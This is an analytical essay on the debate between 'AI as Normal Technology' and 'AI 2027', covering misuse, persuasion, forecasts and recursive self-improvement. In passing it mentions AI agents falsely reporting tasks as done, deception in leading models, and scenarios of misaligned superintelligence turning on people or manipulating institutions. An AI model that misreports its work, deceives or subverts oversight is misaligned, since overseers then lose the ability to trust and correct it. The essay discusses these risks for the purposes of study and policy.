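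The persuasion prediction is harder to test, because participants in most experiments have little to lose by being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized one study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about the people it debated, was more persuasive than human opponents most of the time. Those people had nothing to lose by changing their minds, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction either.

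The critique also cites suicides linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with an AI companion. The people in these cases acted against their own interests in extreme ways, but the cases don't show how large a part the AI played, or whether a skilled human manipulator would have had less influence. There is good reason not to run an experiment that could settle this, because it would have to persuade people to do themselves real harm.

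Even if both predictions hold, people may be less safe than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI that only matches such a team could still give its owner a large advantage by answering thousands of questions a day, and AI that only matches a good con artist could talk to millions of people at once. The AI Futures Project argues more generally that systems no more capable than the brightest humans would still work many times faster, and that anyone with enough computers could copy them.

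### Where to stop misuse

People can also use AI to do harm deliberately. AI companies try to prevent this by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think such training helps against casual offenders but can't be the main defense, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. Someone planning a phishing attack, which tricks people into revealing passwords or other secrets, might ask a model to summarize an employee's social media posts and then to write the employee a persuasive email. Marketers make the same requests, and only the attacker knows that the summary and the email are for phishing.

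Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attack would do its damage. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Giving the model more information about its users would help it judge their intentions, but it would also expose private data and violate the principle of least privilege. The argument is convincing for phishing, where society has had decades to build the filters, but less convincing where downstream defenses are weak.

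In cybersecurity, *AI as Normal Technology* claims that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own software and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Narayanan and Kapoor defended this claim in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They pointed out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

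They were more cautious about the future. AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance," they wrote, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. In a large concession, they consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. A software company can use AI to both find and fix flaws, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff may manage neither, so the same AI could favor defenders in one place and attackers in another.

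*AI is Not Normal Technology* presents biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. AI could contribute to it just by making it easier for people to design and produce dangerous pathogens, without acting on its own. The paper says the most advanced models already help meaningfully with this. Narayanan and Kapoor had called the danger real, but no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. In May 2026 they added that an attacker also needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. They want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, governments to track dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

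The critique is wrong to say that Narayanan and Kapoor have no answer, but it identifies the harder case for them. Unlike a search engine, an AI system can help someone work out why an experiment failed, which takes some of the practical skill they are counting on attackers to lack. People also can't be patched like software, so if screening misses one order, the next line of defense is a vaccine or a quarantine.

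### An asteroid or a nuclear war?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' and users' intentions, a "speculative risk." They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further measurements removed. A 10% risk of nuclear war would be different, because it would mostly reflect events that nobody can foresee, and more observation would not help much.

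Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in this category because the classic stories about it depend on assumptions that researchers can check. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to make deception easier to detect as well as to carry out.

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. It argues that someone who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100% too, and that forecasters have no precise way to calculate that chance either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The group adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust even though nobody has a precise model of that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* places AI on the other side of the distinction,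 because the danger from AI depends on billions of future decisions about how to use it, while an asteroid follows one path that astronomers can measure.

Part of the distinction holds despite these objections. Some questions about AI, such as whether a particular training method produces deceptive models, have answers that research could find. But whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on what companies and governments choose to do, so research alone can't determine the whole risk.

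The group's more important objection is that the label encourages people to treat uncertainty as safety. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its exponential growth, and the other trusted that the world rarely changes so fast. Many people in the second camp dismissed a pandemic as speculation until it arrived. The group wants policymakers to act on their best guess rather than wait for proof, though it does not claim that every scare comes true.

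Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to guard against misalignment by funding research on AI risks, building early warning systems and preparing to change course. They oppose restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that have no solid basis, since experts' estimates of AI risk can differ by orders of magnitude. Astronomers could wait for better evidence about the asteroid because they had seven years before the possible impact and needed only a few more observations. Waiting for better evidence about AI is reasonable if it will come well before the danger, and the two sides also disagree about whether it will.

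### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and shocks, and to reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples of nonproliferation include requiring licenses to build advanced models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such rules would be very hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also fear the rules would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that one flaw could affect the whole economy, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

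Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor list would help no matter how AI develops. They acknowledge that a few, including open releases of models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still recommend pursuing these cautiously.

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are attacking a position that hardly anyone holds. It expects large companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and doesn't want to ban open models while leaving those companies alone. It prefers rules for the companies and treaties between countries, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It also doubts that spreading AI widely helps a government respond to emergencies. As an analogy, it says that officials who suddenly had to cut off a terrorist group's money would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands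 of cryptocurrencies.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the original essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" he had seen about AI, and agreed that average economic growth and unemployment below 5% looked normal. But he disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk. According to them, he argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't anticipate, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation of what companies may release.

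In their May 2026 answer for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their economic argument was never meant to cover misuse. Businesses adopt AI slowly, but an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption," so slow economic change is no evidence that AI is safe. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

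Narayanan and Kapoor call government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm occurs, burdens people not responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They warn that such powers tend to grow. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, and encryption later became the basis of online banking. Controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and think rivals can match the best models within months.

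Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept US limits on exporting them as a modest measure. They also accept that a delay of a few months can be worthwhile if defenders use it, and they somewhat favor voluntary agreements to test models before release. They therefore disagree with Thompson less about whether to slow the spread of dangerous abilities than about how much force to use and what to do with the time gained.

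The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, which they raise themselves, is that resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to improve their defenses. They write that the US federal government isn't known for doing such things well, and that its work on resilience so far has been underwhelming. They warn that if the government doesn't improve, it may have to resort to the harsher restrictions they oppose.

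## Where do they and the authors of "AI 2027" agree and disagree?

How quickly AI spreads and how well people can control it both depend on how capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponents on that question are the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to take over AI research and then improve AI faster than human researchers could. The two groups argued through much of 2025 and then wrote a joint statement listing many points of agreement, most of which concern the years before AI can do everything people can.

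### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to a forecast he published in 2021. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how the next few years might go, with one ending in which AI development slows down and another in which the race continues. Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, summarized the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten.

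In "AI 2027", AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. The better AI then speeds up research even more, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. AI runs most of the economy by about 2029, and if it is misaligned, it could turn on people as early as 2030.

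The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but its members' median estimates were later. Alexander called the story roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario," meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

### The exchanges of 2025

Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately in recorded conversations, and his coauthor Eli Lifland debated Kapoor. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo conceded in one podcast that his 2021 forecast, though eerily accurate about the technology, was mostly wrong about its social effects. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter that reviewed *AI 2027*'s record, Kokotajlo pointed out that one such error, about AI propaganda, was in the 2021 forecast, not *AI 2027*.

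In its written reply from the summer of 2025, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's views on adoption and control and complained that they would not give dates. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared predicting what comes after their scenario to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so the group guessed that they had 50 to 100 years in mind. Even on that timeline, it argued, people should start preparing now, just as earlier generations should have acted sooner on carbon emissions and antibiotic resistance. It still described the pair as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents."

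In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Their restatement of the thesis suggests one reason. Its core is the causal claim that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, which gives individuals and institutions many chances to shape the result. The thesis isn't tied to any particular forecast, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 instead of 2027 is not halfway to Narayanan and Kapoor's view if they still expect it to overcome every obstacle as soon as it arrives.

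### The joint statement

In July 2025, Kapoor attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which he revised with Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

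The statement depends on its definition of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The six authors use the term for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
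| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be normal at all | The *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not; Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on all the main ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about real work |
| Simple errands | AI may still fail at them in 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors expect a fix within about 10 years; Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
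| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |

Both sides think AI before strong AGI is a normal technology, because people whose tasks it takes over can usually move to other tasks. In AI research, too, automating one part leaves another as the bottleneck, so progress speeds up, but not dramatically. Strong AGI would remove this limit because it could learn the new tasks as well as people could. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

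The errand in the statement is booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. None of the authors would be very surprised if AI could not do this reliably at the end of 2029. It might get lost on the site, book nothing and falsely report that it had finished. The authors also expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science."

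The *AI 2027* authors agreed with that "only barely." Their median dates for strong AGI were then 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all later than their estimates when they published the scenario.

On policy, both sides oppose letting current AI control data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agree that it could be catastrophic if a company rapidly improved its AI in secret, because nobody outside the company could oversee it or coordinate a response.

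If AI is normal until strong AGI, then both sides expect slow adoption today, and it is weak evidence against either. Lifland, commenting on Second Thoughts, expected plenty of evidence to appear before strong AGI, but worried that people would not change their minds because none of it would be obviously conclusive.

### Can self-improvement overcome outside limits?

The AI Futures Project calls recursive self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and finds it odd that the original essay treats it as a minor issue. Both groups expect AI to do a growing share of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the share to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect such a moment either, but it thinks continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

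The group's best argument is that the usual obstacles hardly exist inside an AI company. These companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. Most of the speed limits in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concern AI's spread through the rest of society, so this is a strong reply as far as research is concerned.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research itself will run short of something AI cannot produce in the lab, such as real-world data. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the example of an agent that books travel. Its developers have to wait for it to fail with real customers before it can learn from those failures, and customers may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think companies cannot reach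 it just by building larger language models.

The length of each round of improvement also matters. Suppose every round doubles AI's capability. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability grows without limit in that time. If every round takes at least three months, because companies have to train and test each model, capability stays finite at any given time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that infinite growth in a finite time is possible only if the time per round falls rapidly toward zero. But doubling every three months would still multiply capability by 16 in a year.

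Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if AI research sped up enormously, its effects outside the lab would not keep pace. In their guide, they argue that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could work on those limits directly, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

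Narayanan and Kapoor are right that more intelligence would not remove some obstacles. A five-year drug trial takes five years, however clever the researcher. But many delays exist because someone has to give permission, and an AI that was good at persuasion, or made its owners very rich, might get that permission quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends heavily on their prediction that AI will not become much better than people at persuasion.

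In a passage that the joint statement quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that "our whole thesis might be wrong," and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### AI research in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon," the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

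AI agents do less well on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that same month, covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. In October the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success also varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models.

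By these figures, agents complete about half of tasks lasting a few hours at OpenAI and about half of tasks lasting 27 hours in METR's tests, so the horizon is roughly 7 to 14 times shorter in real work. The models and tasks differ, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap in this direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap at a stricter standard of 80% success. At that standard, estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and those implied by *AI 2027* were 111 times that figure.

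Naam also argues that the gap is growing, but this is less certain. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they probably delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. The 46% success rate was also double March's 23%.

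AI is weakest where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised. He and his colleagues reported that when agents tried to do open-ended AI research in the group's own project, CRUX, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

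The strongest evidence for the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz stressed METR's finding that nothing it observed would keep progress from accelerating further. If that is correct, the research bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect have not yet appeared. But outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

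### Mathematics

Both sides expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029, but this expectation was most likely to fail in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in math and coding because a computer can check the solutions, as Newsroom America explained. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

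Finding a proof also requires no patients, customers or permits. This makes mathematics close to a best case for AI, so rapid progress there is weak evidence that progress will be rapid in medicine or economic policy, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect external limits to matter most.

### The forecasts change again

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, and moved its forecasts sharply earlier.

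The AI Futures Project now forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse with strong AGI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world working without AI. Neither has to be good at anything else. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to strong AGI.

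| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland, Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
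| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors think 2027 likely |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though the group urgently wants companies and governments to slow it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied.

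Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but the evidence for the new dates is weaker than their precision suggests. METR's report influenced them most, and AI's contribution to research is hard to measure. Earlier in the year, Lifland had called the group's own figure for that contribution "more of an educated guess," and the group had already lowered its estimate for early 2025. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent checks, since most of them extend recent trends at AI companies.

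### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand now

In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan said that the normal technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," for example through recursive self-improvement. This is more guarded than the original essay, in which he and Kapoor wrote that their argument for slow impact would hold even if AI research sped up without limit. They had admitted the possibility of a discontinuity only briefly in 2025, but Narayanan now included it in the main claim.

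Narayanan still doubted that the exception would apply soon. He said he takes self-improvement seriously but is not "losing sleep over it," because no milestone that a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He added that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years may decide to get rich quickly before their skills lose value. If AI amplifies human work instead, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to build those skills. He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, with people and AI forming a "co-superintelligence."

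On November 10, 2026, the day the AI Futures Project published its new forecasts, Kapoor and colleagues launched STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Its founders still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. But the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They think most existing tests rely too much on tasks with checkable answers, so they plan to repeat the CRUX experiments regularly with newer models, partly for early warning if they are wrong.

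They also want to remove some of the bottlenecks. They agree that clinical trials, more than the discovery of new drugs, hold back AI's benefits in medicine, but they go on to ask how testing could become faster, perhaps by doing more of it through computer simulation. Faster testing would bring those benefits sooner, but it would also weaken one of the outside limits that their forecast of slow change relies on.
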